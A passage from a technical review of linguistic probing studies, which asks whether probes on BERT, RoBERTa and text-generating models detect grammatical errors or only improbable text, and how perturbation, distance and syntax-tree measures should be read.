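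Some errors may also form related groups. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found that subject–verb agreement and other kinds of agreement involve overlapping sets of units in seven models (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2025).

### False alarms on intact sentences

Wu and Ettinger also ran the trained probes on 10,000 intact sentences from SubjNum, the SentEval task on subject number. The table gives the false-alarm rates, meaning the share of these sentences that the probes labelled as changed.

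| Probe trained on | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Mod-Noun | 4.9% | 7.73% |
| Verb-Ob | 2.61% | 3.6% |
| SubN-ObN | 4.81% | 7.83% |
| Agree-Shift | 31.98% | 22.13% |

The agreement probes did far worse here than on their own test sets. BERT's probe was 87.5% accurate on its own test set, so even if all its errors there were on intact sentences, it mislabelled only 25% of them. Most of the additional errors involve past-tense verbs. The agreement rule alters only present-tense verbs, so the probe saw few past-tense verbs in training. SubjNum's sentences, however, come from books, where most stories are told in the past tense.

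This problem is hard to fix by adding data. Most English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the extra sentences would all be intact. The probe could then use the past tense itself as a sign that a sentence is intact.

The three reordering probes often raised false alarms on the same sentences. For BERT, 7.3% of the sentences flagged by at least one probe were flagged by all three, and for RoBERTa 9.6%. These percentages look small, but they are far above what chance would produce. If the probes' errors were independent, the expected number of sentences flagged by all three would be

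10,000 × 0.049 × 0.0261 × 0.0481 ≈ 0.6

for BERT and about 2 for RoBERTa. The published percentages imply about 66 and 127.

Many of these sentences are odd, such as "Three rusty screws down and Beth spoke, making him jump." Wu and Ettinger take this as support for a general notion of syntactic oddity. The overlap shows that the probes share some cue, but the cue could also be unusual punctuation or a rare kind of sentence.

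When only one probe raised a false alarm, the cue appears to have been narrower. The Mod-Noun probes reacted to phrases that end in an adjective, such as "a lovely misty gray", and the Verb-Ob probes to sentences that end in a verb, such as "Slowly, the gatehouse rose." The SubN-ObN probes reacted to nouns that are rarely subjects, such as "bases". All three patterns suggest that the probes had partly learned which words usually occur in which positions.

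### Removing the function words

Wu and Ettinger removed all function words and trained new probes to measure how much the position of the content words contributes. "A man wearing a yellow scarf a bike rides" becomes "man wearing yellow scarf bike rides", and the intact version becomes "man wearing yellow scarf rides bike". This keeps the relative order of the content words but removes the articles and prepositions that mark the boundaries and roles of phrases.

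Accuracy fell for Skip-thoughts, GenSen, BERT and RoBERTa on all tasks. BERT and RoBERTa fell substantially on the three reordering tasks but stayed well above chance, so the order of content words accounts for part of their success. This remaining success need not be entirely superficial, since "scarf yellow" breaks a rule of English even without an article. Part of the drop in accuracy could also simply reflect how little text without function words the encoders had seen during their own training.

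Wu and Ettinger cite false-alarm rates as further support for the role of coarse position. Probes trained without function words had lower false-alarm rates on the SubjNum sentences in seven of eight cases. This is weak evidence on its own, because a probe that rarely predicts "changed" would also have a low false-alarm rate.

Rough position is less useful for identifying which noun is the subject. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes on the vectors of individual nouns to tell subjects from objects. They tested the probes on swapped sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", using only sentences in which both nouns had the same number. In the higher layers of BERT and GPT-2, the probes still identified the roles with high accuracy, so the vectors contained information about the actual word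 order and not just about the roles those nouns usually play.

Papadimitriou and colleagues next trained and tested probes on scrambled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. This preserves whether a noun is near the beginning or the end of the sentence. Accuracy on nouns in unusual roles fell close to chance. A noun's rough position was therefore not enough to identify its role, though it may still help a probe detect that a sentence has been changed.

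### Two conclusions and a worry about probability

Wu and Ettinger conclude that the best scores on their tasks reflect a reasonable amount of genuine sensitivity to syntax, but that superficial cues can inflate those scores considerably. So they advise caution in treating success on reordering tasks, including SentEval's, as evidence of deep syntactic knowledge.

They also worry that the general sign of error may only indicate improbable text. BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict hidden words from their context, and an error usually makes the surrounding words harder to predict. A model could assign a low probability to "scarf yellow" just because the two words rarely occur in that order. The transfer test can't rule this out, because all four changes tend to make a sentence less probable.

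Wu and Ettinger regard some of this overlap as unavoidable and harmless. Ungrammatical sentences should be less probable, and a model may need information about grammar to assign them lower probability. Their experiments do not show whether the probes detected that information or only low probability. Li and Kim later tested this directly, as did Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*.

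## Probes trained on random edits and tested on grammaticality

A probe that has learned a general sign of error should also work on faulty sentences that weren't generated by its training script, such as examples linguists write to illustrate a rule. Two studies from 2026 test this with text-generating language models instead of dedicated sentence encoders. The probes take hidden states as input, the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer. A text-generating model processes tokens from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state, usually that of a full stop, can reflect the whole sentence. Using that vector alone also avoids the dilution caused by mean pooling.

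### Three random edits

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and from books, and assigned each sentence one of three edits.

| Edit | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 1 to 5 random words | She bursts into tears and walks away. | She bursts into tears fringe and walks away. |
| Delete 1 to 5 random words | They allowed this country to be credible. | They allowed to be credible. |
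| Shuffle 5 neighbouring tokens | Have you been reading Spencer? | you reading Spencer Have been? |

The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Wang and colleagues trained it on 80% of the sentences and used the rest to choose the layer and the penalty's strength. They tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. All six are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The best layers were near the middle, such as layer 10 of 16 in the smallest model and 18 of 42 in the largest.

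A random edit can leave a sentence grammatical, for example by deleting "usual" from "What is his usual food, Nelly?" Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge 5,000 pairs of original and changed sentences. It rejected 93.72% of the changed sentences and accepted 93.72% of the originals. The two figures would match if the model had picked the better sentence in each pair, which is easier than judging each sentence separately, but it isn't clear whether it did this.

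The edits also leave surface cues. The script chose the inserted words from a list that contains each word of the corpus once, so a rare name such as "Krenz" was as likely to appear as "the". Shuffling often moves the capital letter away from the start of the sentence. A high score on more sentences edited in the same way would be weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, particularly as there is no lexical baseline. Tests on sentences without these cues are more informative.

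### Results on English grammar tests

BLiMP is a collection of 67 datasets, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". SyntaxGym contains sentences such as "The farmer near the clerks know many people". The third test is CoLA, the collection of expert judgements that Wu and Ettinger used for training.

Wang and colleagues compared the probe's score with each sentence's mean log probability per token, which avoids penalizing long sentences. For BLiMP they used two measures. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher than its partner. The AUC compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, regardless of content. The table gives ranges across the six models, based on the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

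| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, paired accuracy | 0.75–0.80 | 0.81–0.88 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.72–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The probe did better than its own model's string probability in every case, though for one OLMo model the difference in paired accuracy was only about 0.01.

The BLiMP results for subject–verb agreement are especially relevant to perturbation probing because none of the three training edits changes a word's form. The probe's AUC on agreement was 0.76 to 0.86, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for string probability. A random deletion can accidentally create an agreement error, for instance by removing "and Ann" from "Tom and Ann are here", but this must be rare. So most of the probe's success on agreement must come from something that agreement errors share with missing, extra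 or misplaced words.

String probability still did better than the probe on some phenomena. For ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words that the context supplies, its paired accuracy was 0.82 to 0.89, and the probe's was 0.71 to 0.78.

Transfer worked much better in the opposite direction. Probes trained on BLiMP detected the random edits with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. Random edits are easy to detect even for a probe not trained on them, so a score of 0.97 on them is less impressive than 0.79 on BLiMP.

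### Plausibility and other languages

Wang and colleagues also tested the probe on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was substantially worse than string probability at identifying the more plausible sentence. This is a desirable result for a grammar probe, and it would be hard to explain if the probe only tracked sentence probability.

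The English-trained probe also worked to some extent in six other languages. The table shows results for the smallest and largest of the four models tested. The figures are AUCs, except in the two rows for pairs, which give paired accuracy.

| Test language | Llama, 1B: probability | Llama, 1B: probe | Gemma, 9B: probability | Gemma, 9B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
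| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch, pairs | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Chinese, pairs | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Transfer is weak in the small Llama model, where most AUCs are below 0.6, and much better in the larger Gemma model. On the Dutch pairs, string probability does better than the probe in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09.

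When Wang and colleagues trained probes for the small Llama model on the other languages' test sets, transfer was poorer, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60. They suggest that English dominates the models' internal vectors because it dominates their training text. However, they trained these probes on linguistic test sets rather than random edits, which may partly explain the poorer transfer. Training probes on random edits of Dutch or Russian text would separate the two explanations.

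### The mass-mean probe

Li and Kim used an even simpler classifier, the mass-mean probe. It needs only the average vector of the grammatical training sentences, μ₁, and that of the ungrammatical ones, μ₀. The difference between them is a direction in the space of vectors:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The probe's output for a new sentence with the vector x is

g(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probe's output, g(x), lies between 0 and 1, as in logistic regression. The probe classifies the sentence as grammatical if g(x) is above 0.5, which happens when θ·x is positive. Li and Kim first subtract the overall average from every vector so that zero is a sensible cut-off for θ·x.

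If the averages are μ₁ = (1, 0.5) and μ₀ = (−1, −0.5), then θ = (2, 1). A sentence with the vector (0.5, −0.4) has θ·x = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and g(x) ≈ 0.65, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate the training sentences, whereas this probe only subtracts one average from another. It is therefore less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. But it can't reduce the weight of an entry that varies a lot for unrelated reasons, so it may miss information that logistic regression would find. Li and Kim also used only the final layer, although the middle layers worked best for Wang and colleagues. For both reasons, their accuracies probably understate how much information is available.

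The researchers tested 25 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, Llama and Qwen3 families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they built the probe from 1,600 example sentences taken from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, and tested it on BLiMP. They counted a dataset as a success if the probe's average accuracy was at least five points higher than that of probes built with shuffled labels and the difference was significant.

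The smallest Pythia model succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%) and the largest Qwen3 model on 63 (94.0%). Each of the other 23 models succeeded on at least 27. An accuracy of just 56% can count as success, since shuffled labels give about 50%. Even in five of the best models, successful probes in English averaged only 66.6% accuracy.

The probe's advantage over string probability also depended on model size. In paired comparisons, the probe ranged from 13.4 points worse to 6.9 points better than string probability, and it generally compared better on larger models. Wang and colleagues tested no models below a billion parameters, which may be one reason their probe always beat string probability on BLiMP as a whole.

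### Before and after the error

Forty of the BLiMP datasets mark the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical. In "These dogs likes to jump", that word is "likes". Li and Kim trained separate probes on the token before the error, the error itself and the final punctuation mark.

The token before the error serves as a control. When the model has processed only "These dogs", there is no error yet, so a probe that succeeds there must be using some other difference between the two classes. Probes at this position scored within three points of probes with shuffled labels, while probes at the error and at the end detected a signal in all 25 models. This control would not work with BERT or most other encoders, because their vector for "dogs" also depends on the words that follow.

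Li and Kim also built a probe from each of the 40 datasets and tested it on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations per model. Leaving out combinations from the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average when the probe read the end of the sentence. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than between phenomena, and 14 points higher when the probe read the error word. BERT showed a similar mix of general and specific signs in the first transfer tests. Similar sentence lengths and shared vocabulary explained some of the differences in accuracy, but after Li and Kim adjusted for them, the probes still did much better than with shuffled labels.

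Transfer from English to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin varied by model. English-trained probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the test language in the two Llama models, but far less often in one OLMo model and one Qwen3 model. Therefore, only some language models develop a sign of error that works across languages.

### Why an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable

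Wu and Ettinger worried that a general sign of error might only indicate improbable text. How serious this objection is depends on how probability and grammaticality are related. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from the idea that a writer has a message m in mind and usually expresses it correctly, but occasionally makes an error. With some simplifying assumptions, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly that of its message:

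P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(m).

For a sentence with one error, it is

P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ (ε/K) · P(m),

where ε is the small probability of making an error and K is the number of different errors that are possible.

If two sentences share a message, the grammatical one should be more probable, because ε/K is less than 1. If their messages differ, the ungrammatical one can easily be more probable. Suppose ε/K is 1/1,000, the message of "The moon emerges" has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and that of "The moons emerge" has a probability of 10⁻¹³, since people rarely write about several moons. Then the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" has a probability of 10⁻¹², ten times that of "The moons emerge". These numbers are invented, but GPT-2 does give "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

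On this account, string probability should distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well within pairs but poorly in a mixed pool. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on several English datasets. Accuracy on pairs was about 80%, but the AUC on pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75, even after they corrected for length or word frequency. They also predicted that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be correlated, because both depend on the same message, and they found this in English and Chinese.

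The same account helps explain the results in other languages. In Dutch, pairing raised the Gemma model's string-probability score from 0.63 to 0.86, but the probe's only from 0.73 to 0.84, which is expected if the message affects the probe less. The account could also explain the AUCs below 0.5 for Russian, if the ungrammatical sentences in the test set tend to express more ordinary messages.

### The dispute over string probability

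In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) reject probability as a measure of grammatical knowledge. They took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd) or "cold laptops" (nonsensical). They used 50 sentences of each kind and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability, in eight models.

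All the changes raised surprisal, but endings like "cold laptops" raised it more than ungrammatical ones in all eight models. Endings like "cold tears" had about the same effect as ungrammatical ones in seven models and a larger effect in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors have no distinctive effect on surprisal. In their view, minimal pairs (sentences that differ in only one respect) seem to show such an effect only because the experimenter has allowed a single kind of fault.

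This result doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' account, since a craving for cold laptops is a very improbable message. Both sides accept that low probability alone doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. They disagree about whether success on well-matched pairs is evidence of grammatical knowledge. Hu and colleagues have the better argument on that point, because matching holds other causes constant, as any controlled experiment does. But pairs are rarely matched perfectly, and Leivada and colleagues are right that many claims about grammar need another kind of evidence. A probe might supply that evidence if it doesn't just measure probability in another way.

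### Do the probes only detect improbable sentences?

Wang and colleagues found rank correlations between the probe's score and string probability of only 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA and 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym. These should be close to 1 if the score were string probability in another form, though even a perfect grammar detector would show some correlation.

Li and Kim reversed the usual relation between probability and grammaticality in the training data. They took the grammatical training sentences from the least probable 20% and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%, always from datasets other than the one used for testing. A probe that had learned only probability would treat improbable sentences as grammatical and do badly on ordinary test sentences. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, and rose by 6.12 in one. This is the best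 evidence that the probes do not depend on the probability of the whole sentence.

However, the hidden states contain information about probability. Wang and colleagues trained a linear model to predict average log-probability from the last token's hidden state and tested it on BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, where it explained 51% to 68% of the variation. Adding string probability as an input to the grammaticality probe didn't consistently improve its scores. Probability may not help, or the hidden state may already provide the relevant information, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

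These tests do not address the possibility that a probe detects a single very unexpected word instead of a low probability for the whole sentence. Suppose a five-word sentence full of rare words has a surprisal of 8 at each word, and a faulty sentence full of common words has surprisals of 3, 3, 15, 3 and 3. The faulty sentence has the lower average surprisal, 5.4 against 8, and so the higher string probability, but a probe that detects the peak of 15 would still flag it. Such a probe's scores would correlate only moderately with string probability, and the reversed training data would not reduce its accuracy much, because the ungrammatical sentences would still contain the unexpected word.

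The results on plausibility count against this explanation, though they do not rule it out. An absurd word is also unexpected, and Leivada and colleagues found that endings like "cold laptops" were more surprising than reversed words like "water cold". A probe that detects surprising words should therefore do well on implausible sentences, but Wang and colleagues' probes did worse on them than string probability did. Running the probes on both of Leivada and colleagues' sentence types would be a more direct test.

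### How much plausibility affects the probes

The probes are slightly sensitive to plausibility and related properties. Li and Kim tested grammar probes on 26 datasets in which the sentences differ in properties such as truth, plausibility or how easily a reader can picture them. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% of the tests on grammar. Probes built from the 26 datasets succeeded in 11.5% of the tests on grammar.

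In another experiment, they trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, half of which were also ungrammatical. Accuracy was on average only 1.06 points lower than on plausible test sentences. Probes that detected any kind of oddness should have had trouble telling the two halves apart.

They also removed the shared part from the probe itself. If φ is the direction that separates, say, plausible from implausible sentences, then

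θ′ = θ − (θ·φ/φ·φ) φ

is what remains of the grammar direction after subtracting its overlap with φ. With θ = (2, 1) and φ = (0, 1), θ′ is (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second entry. Probes with the adjusted direction were about as accurate as before. When Li and Kim instead subtracted the average direction of other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance. The grammar probes therefore share much more with one another than with the probes for plausibility or truth.

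### What this changes in reading a detection score

The two studies make it more reasonable to read a detection score as evidence about grammar, but only if the probe also detects errors of a different kind from those it was trained on. They don't make a score on the training edit alone, such as Morph Call's 0.99 for missing stop-words, any more informative. Testing the same probe on BLiMP or CoLA would show how much of the score depends on something more general, and would require no new training data.

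The findings can't be applied directly to the encoders in Morph Call. Text-generating models learn to predict each next word, which may be why they register errors so widely. An encoder trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings has less need to preserve the difference between "The girl has" and "The girls has".

The studies also don't show that the models rely on what the probes find. Li and Kim point out that the probes detect some errors better than string probability does, and infer that grammatical information in the hidden states doesn't always reach the output. But if Hu and colleagues are right, a model could use this information fully and still give some ungrammatical sentences high probabilities, because the messages they express are common. Only comparisons within well-matched pairs bear on this question, and in those comparisons the probes' results differ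 less from those of string probability.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 models and found no clear connection between a model's probing accuracy and its performance on BLiMP. The probes were not trained to detect errors, so the result may not apply to grammaticality probes.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, tested directly whether language models rely on verb bias, the tendency of a verb to appear in one sentence structure more than another. When they edited the bias in vectors extracted from the models, the structures that the models preferred shifted accordingly. The vectors also contained a signal of how wrong the models' predictions had been, but the models did not use it when producing text. The direction θ could be a signal that the model uses or one that it does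 not, and Li and Kim leave its causal role to future work.

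## Measuring how far the vector moves, without a classifier

A probe's score depends partly on the probe, including its type and its training sentences. A simpler test trains nothing. The experimenter encodes the original sentence and the changed one, and measures how far apart the two vectors are. The usual measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity:

distance(u, v) = 1 − u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

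Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors.

### A tiny movement that a probe detects perfectly

Suppose that deleting an article always adds 0.5 to the third entry of a sentence vector and changes nothing else.

| | Intact | Article deleted |
|---|---|---|
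| Sentence A | (8, 6, 0) | (8, 6, 0.5) |
| Sentence B | (6, 8, 0) | (6, 8, 0.5) |

Each sentence's vector moves by a cosine distance of 0.00125, while the distance between A and B is 0.04, 32 times as much. A probe that reads the third entry still has an AUC of 1.0, because the vectors always move in the same direction.

Now suppose another edit turns A's vector into (6, 8, 0) and B's into (8, 6, 0). Each sentence moves by 0.04, but the changed sentences have the same two vectors as the intact ones, so no probe can do better than chance at telling them apart. A probe's score depends on how consistently the edit moves the vectors, but distance measures only how far they move.

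Real encoders show a similar mismatch between cosine similarity and probe performance. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compares different vectors for the same sentence, including the mean of its word vectors and the vector of the special opening token. In the transformer encoders Electra and DeBERTa, these two vectors were almost at right angles, but linear probes did about equally well on both in most kinds of linguistic task. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were very similar, but the probes' results differed widely. The study compared pooling methods rather than edited sentences, but it is still a good reason not to infer a probe's score from the distance between vectors.

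Distances are also hard to compare between encoders. In some, nearly all vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity. *CDAE* (2026), which trains an encoder to keep damaged sentences close to their originals, therefore adds a ranking test. It checks whether the original is the changed sentence's nearest neighbour among all the intact sentences. In the example above, the deleted article passes and the other edit fails.

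### Moving phrases and breaking them

The distance a vector moves after one edit means little unless it is compared with the distance it moves after a similar edit. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) built their experiments in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* around such controls. They worked mainly with BERT, from 2018, and repeated key results with four transformers from 2019. All five models are old by current standards.

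Instead of pooling the word vectors, they kept them all. Let Z be the table of an original sentence's T word vectors, each with d entries, and let Z′ be the table for the changed sentence after its words have returned to their original order. Then

distortion = ‖Z − Z′‖ / √(Td),

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. Restoring the order means that the measure ignores the movement of the words and captures only how their vectors changed. With static vectors, the distortion would be exactly 0.

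Alleman and colleagues first rescaled every entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two tables were unrelated, the squared difference in each entry would then average 2, so the distortion would be about √2, or 1.41. A distortion near 1.41 therefore means the changed sentence's vectors have as little in common with the original's as randomly drawn vectors would.

In the main experiment, they swapped two spans of words. Take "The man fed a dog near home":

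- Swapping the phrases "the man" and "a dog" gives "A dog fed the man near home".
- Swapping "man fed" and "dog near", which are equally long but are not phrases, gives "The dog near a man fed home".

Swapping phrases distorted BERT's vectors less than swapping other spans of the same length. The difference also appeared in the vectors of words that had not moved, so the encoder had spread the effect of the swap through the sentence. However, swapping spans that are not phrases also separates words that often occur together and produces much less probable text, and either of these could explain the result instead of phrase structure.

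Another experiment dealt with the first of these problems. Alleman and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words, which either belonged to the same phrase, like "old" and "man" in "the old man slept", or did not, like "man" and "slept". They estimated how strongly two words w and v attract each other using pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [p(w, v) / (p(w) p(v))],

which is high when the pair occurs more often than the words' separate frequencies would predict. The table shows how much less a swap within a phrase distorted the vectors than a swap across a boundary.

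| BERT layer | Difference in distortion | Difference after adjusting for PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| 12 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

In the last layer, about three-quarters of the difference remains after the adjustment, so word pairs alone do not explain it. In the first layer, the adjusted difference is indistinguishable from zero. The effect is reliable but small, since even 0.042 is 3% of the distortion expected from a random draw. Distortion also increased with the number of phrase boundaries between the two words, especially in later layers.

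Shuffling blocks of one or two words made the vectors diverge in the early layers, but shuffling blocks of up to seven words made them diverge only in deeper ones. Early layers therefore seem to draw mostly on nearby words and later layers on longer stretches of text.

Alleman and colleagues acknowledge that a vector can move far without any change in the grammatical information it carries, so they trained linear probes on intact sentences and tested them on sentences with swapped neighbours. Greater distortion was consistently related to worse reconstruction of the parse tree, but only weakly to worse predictions of parts of speech. At least some of the movement therefore affected information about sentence structure.

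### How much of the syntax tree survives

Another way to avoid training a probe is to extract a syntax tree from the encoder before and after the change. Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) did this in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street* with three kinds of reordering in English, Swedish and Russian, using 10,000 sentence pairs for each of the nine datasets.

| Task | Original | Changed |
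|---|---|---|
| NgramShift (within a phrase) | He did not go to school yesterday | He did not go school to yesterday |
| ClauseShift (whole clauses) | He manages to tell her that she has been resurrected | That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her |
| RandomShift (all words) | She wanted to go to London | Wanted London go she to to |

The encoders were M-BERT (2018) and the encoder half of M-BART (2020). M-BART's training included restoring shuffled text, so Taktasheva and colleagues expected it to handle the changes better.

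They obtained the trees in two ways. One used the attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector draws on every other word. The other hid words and measured how much hiding one affected the model's output for another. In both cases, an algorithm then found the tree that connected all the words with the strongest links. Its score is the proportion of links that match the correct tree, regardless of their direction, and the result of interest is the loss:

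loss = score for the original − score for the changed sentence.

Reordering words within phrases or moving clauses lowered scores little or not at all, while shuffling all the words lowered them more. For a Swedish sentence about mosses, one attention head in M-BERT scored 0.86 both before and after a phrase-level change. For "Iyassu stoned me with gold", shuffling the words lowered the same head's score by 0.33. M-BART's scores generally fell less than M-BERT's when the trees were derived by hiding words.

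But the average trees were poor to begin with. A random tree over n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, so it scores about 0.10 for a sentence of 20 words, the average English length in ClauseShift, and 0.18 for one of 11 words, the average in RandomShift. The published scores for M-BERT's attention weights are about 0.20 and 0.37, roughly twice chance in both tasks. Falling to chance would lower the score by 0.10 in ClauseShift but 0.19 in RandomShift. The larger loss from shuffling may partly reflect a score that started further above chance.

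A small loss could also mean either that the encoder recovered the structure despite the unusual order or that the extracted tree never depended much on order. The second explanation has some support, because replacing M-BERT's position encodings with random numbers only slightly affected the trees extracted from its attention weights.

A small loss also does not mean that the encoder treats the two versions alike. Taktasheva and colleagues estimated sentence probabilities too, and these fell further as the changes became larger. Both models assigned significantly different probabilities to the original and changed sentences. A change can therefore affect M-BART's probabilities while barely affecting its trees. Such a difference is not always a sign of grammatical knowledge, because the changed sentence may still be grammatical. The ClauseShift example is formal but acceptable English, and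 Russian allows much freer word order.

### Morph Call's comparison across layers

Besides training probes, Mikhailov and colleagues compared the original and changed versions layer by layer. Their typical example is stop-word removal in German. They used the opening token's vectors for this comparison, whereas their probes used mean-pooled vectors. They compared three combinations: both versions encoded by the original model, both encoded by the model fine-tuned on parts of speech, and one version encoded by each model.

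When the same model encoded both versions, the two sets of vectors tended to become more similar in layers 7 to 12. Mikhailov and colleagues suggest that these layers may restore the meaning of the damaged sentences. The biggest differences appeared when the original model encoded one version and the fine-tuned model encoded the other. These differences were in layers 1 to 6 in XLM-R and MiniLM, and in all layers in M-BERT and DistilBERT. Since that comparison changes both the sentence and the model, it can't isolate the effect of the missing words.

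The similarity measure limits the conclusion because it does not show how far an individual sentence moves. Mikhailov and colleagues describe it as canonical correlation analysis, but its name in their code, "ckasim", suggests a related measure called centred kernel alignment. Both subtract each set's average vector and then compare how the vectors in the two sets are arranged.

Because of this, they cannot detect the movement that a linear probe detects most easily. In the example with A and B, deleting an article adds the same amount to both vectors. Subtracting the averages gives (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) for both the intact and the changed sentences, so the similarity is perfect even though the probe's AUC is also perfect. High similarity in the upper layers therefore does not rule out a clear trace of the missing stop-words.

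It may also explain why the trend is reversed in the reordering experiments. Alleman and colleagues found that broken phrases caused more distortion in later layers, and Taktasheva and colleagues found that individual words' vectors generally became less similar to their originals towards the output. The experiments differ in their edits, vectors and measures, so greater robustness in later layers is not a general finding about transformers.

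### An extra article and an extra "not"

In a system that searches by meaning, an edit that changes a sentence's meaning should move the vector further than one that doesn't. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) proposes a test of this called Concept Separation Curves. A script inserts either an article or the word "not" ("niet" in Dutch) at a random place in a sentence. From "giving orders" it might produce "giving the orders" and "giving not orders". Both edits add one word, and the script makes up to three versions of each.

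The experimenters then plot two curves, one for the cosine similarities between the originals and the sentences with an extra article, and the other for the sentences with an extra "not". Each curve has a total area of 1. The score is the area that they share:

overlap = Σ min(article curve, negation curve).

An overlap of 0 means the two edits have completely separate effects on similarity, and 1 means the curves are identical. The table shows results for short Dutch skill descriptions and for sentences from web pages. "Short" web sentences are about as long as the skill descriptions, nearly all of which have fewer than ten tokens.

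| Encoder | Dutch skills | Dutch web, short | Dutch web, all | English web, short | English web, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| fastText (Dutch) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| GroNLP (Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| MPNet (English) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

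GroNLP separates the two edits best in Dutch, and LaBSE does so best in English. Overlap is usually higher for longer sentences, where one extra word makes less difference. Keuren and colleagues present these transformers as state-of-the-art, but GroNLP dates from 2019 and MPNet from 2020. Newer embedding models may behave differently.

Weighted word counts are a useful baseline because they contain no information about how words combine. Their overlap on the Dutch skills is still only 0.30, not far from LaBSE's 0.20. The weight is higher for words that occur in few sentences, so an extra "niet" (not) can move the vector further than an extra "de" (the) just because it is rarer. Low overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents negation. GroNLP's 0.09 on short Dutch web sentences is much stronger evidence, since word counts score 0.77 there.

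The overlap also doesn't show which edit moves the vector further. On the Dutch skills, fastText's vectors moved more for an extra article than for an extra "niet", the opposite of the desired result. An encoder whose vectors always moved more for the article could have an overlap of 0.

MPNet's curves are nearly identical and have a second peak near −1, which would mean that one extra word often reversed the vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to the positions of words and resembles a hashing algorithm, which gives unrelated codes to similar inputs. A fault in the experiment seems at least as likely. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) used an MPNet sentence encoder to compare chatbots' repeated answers to the same health questions. The average cosine similarities were about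 0.86 and 0.94, although the wording varied.

The edits don't cleanly separate form from meaning either. Inserting a word at a random place often makes the sentence ungrammatical, and "giving not orders" is not a normal negation. An article can also affect meaning, as Keuren and colleagues point out by contrasting "a bike" with "the bike".

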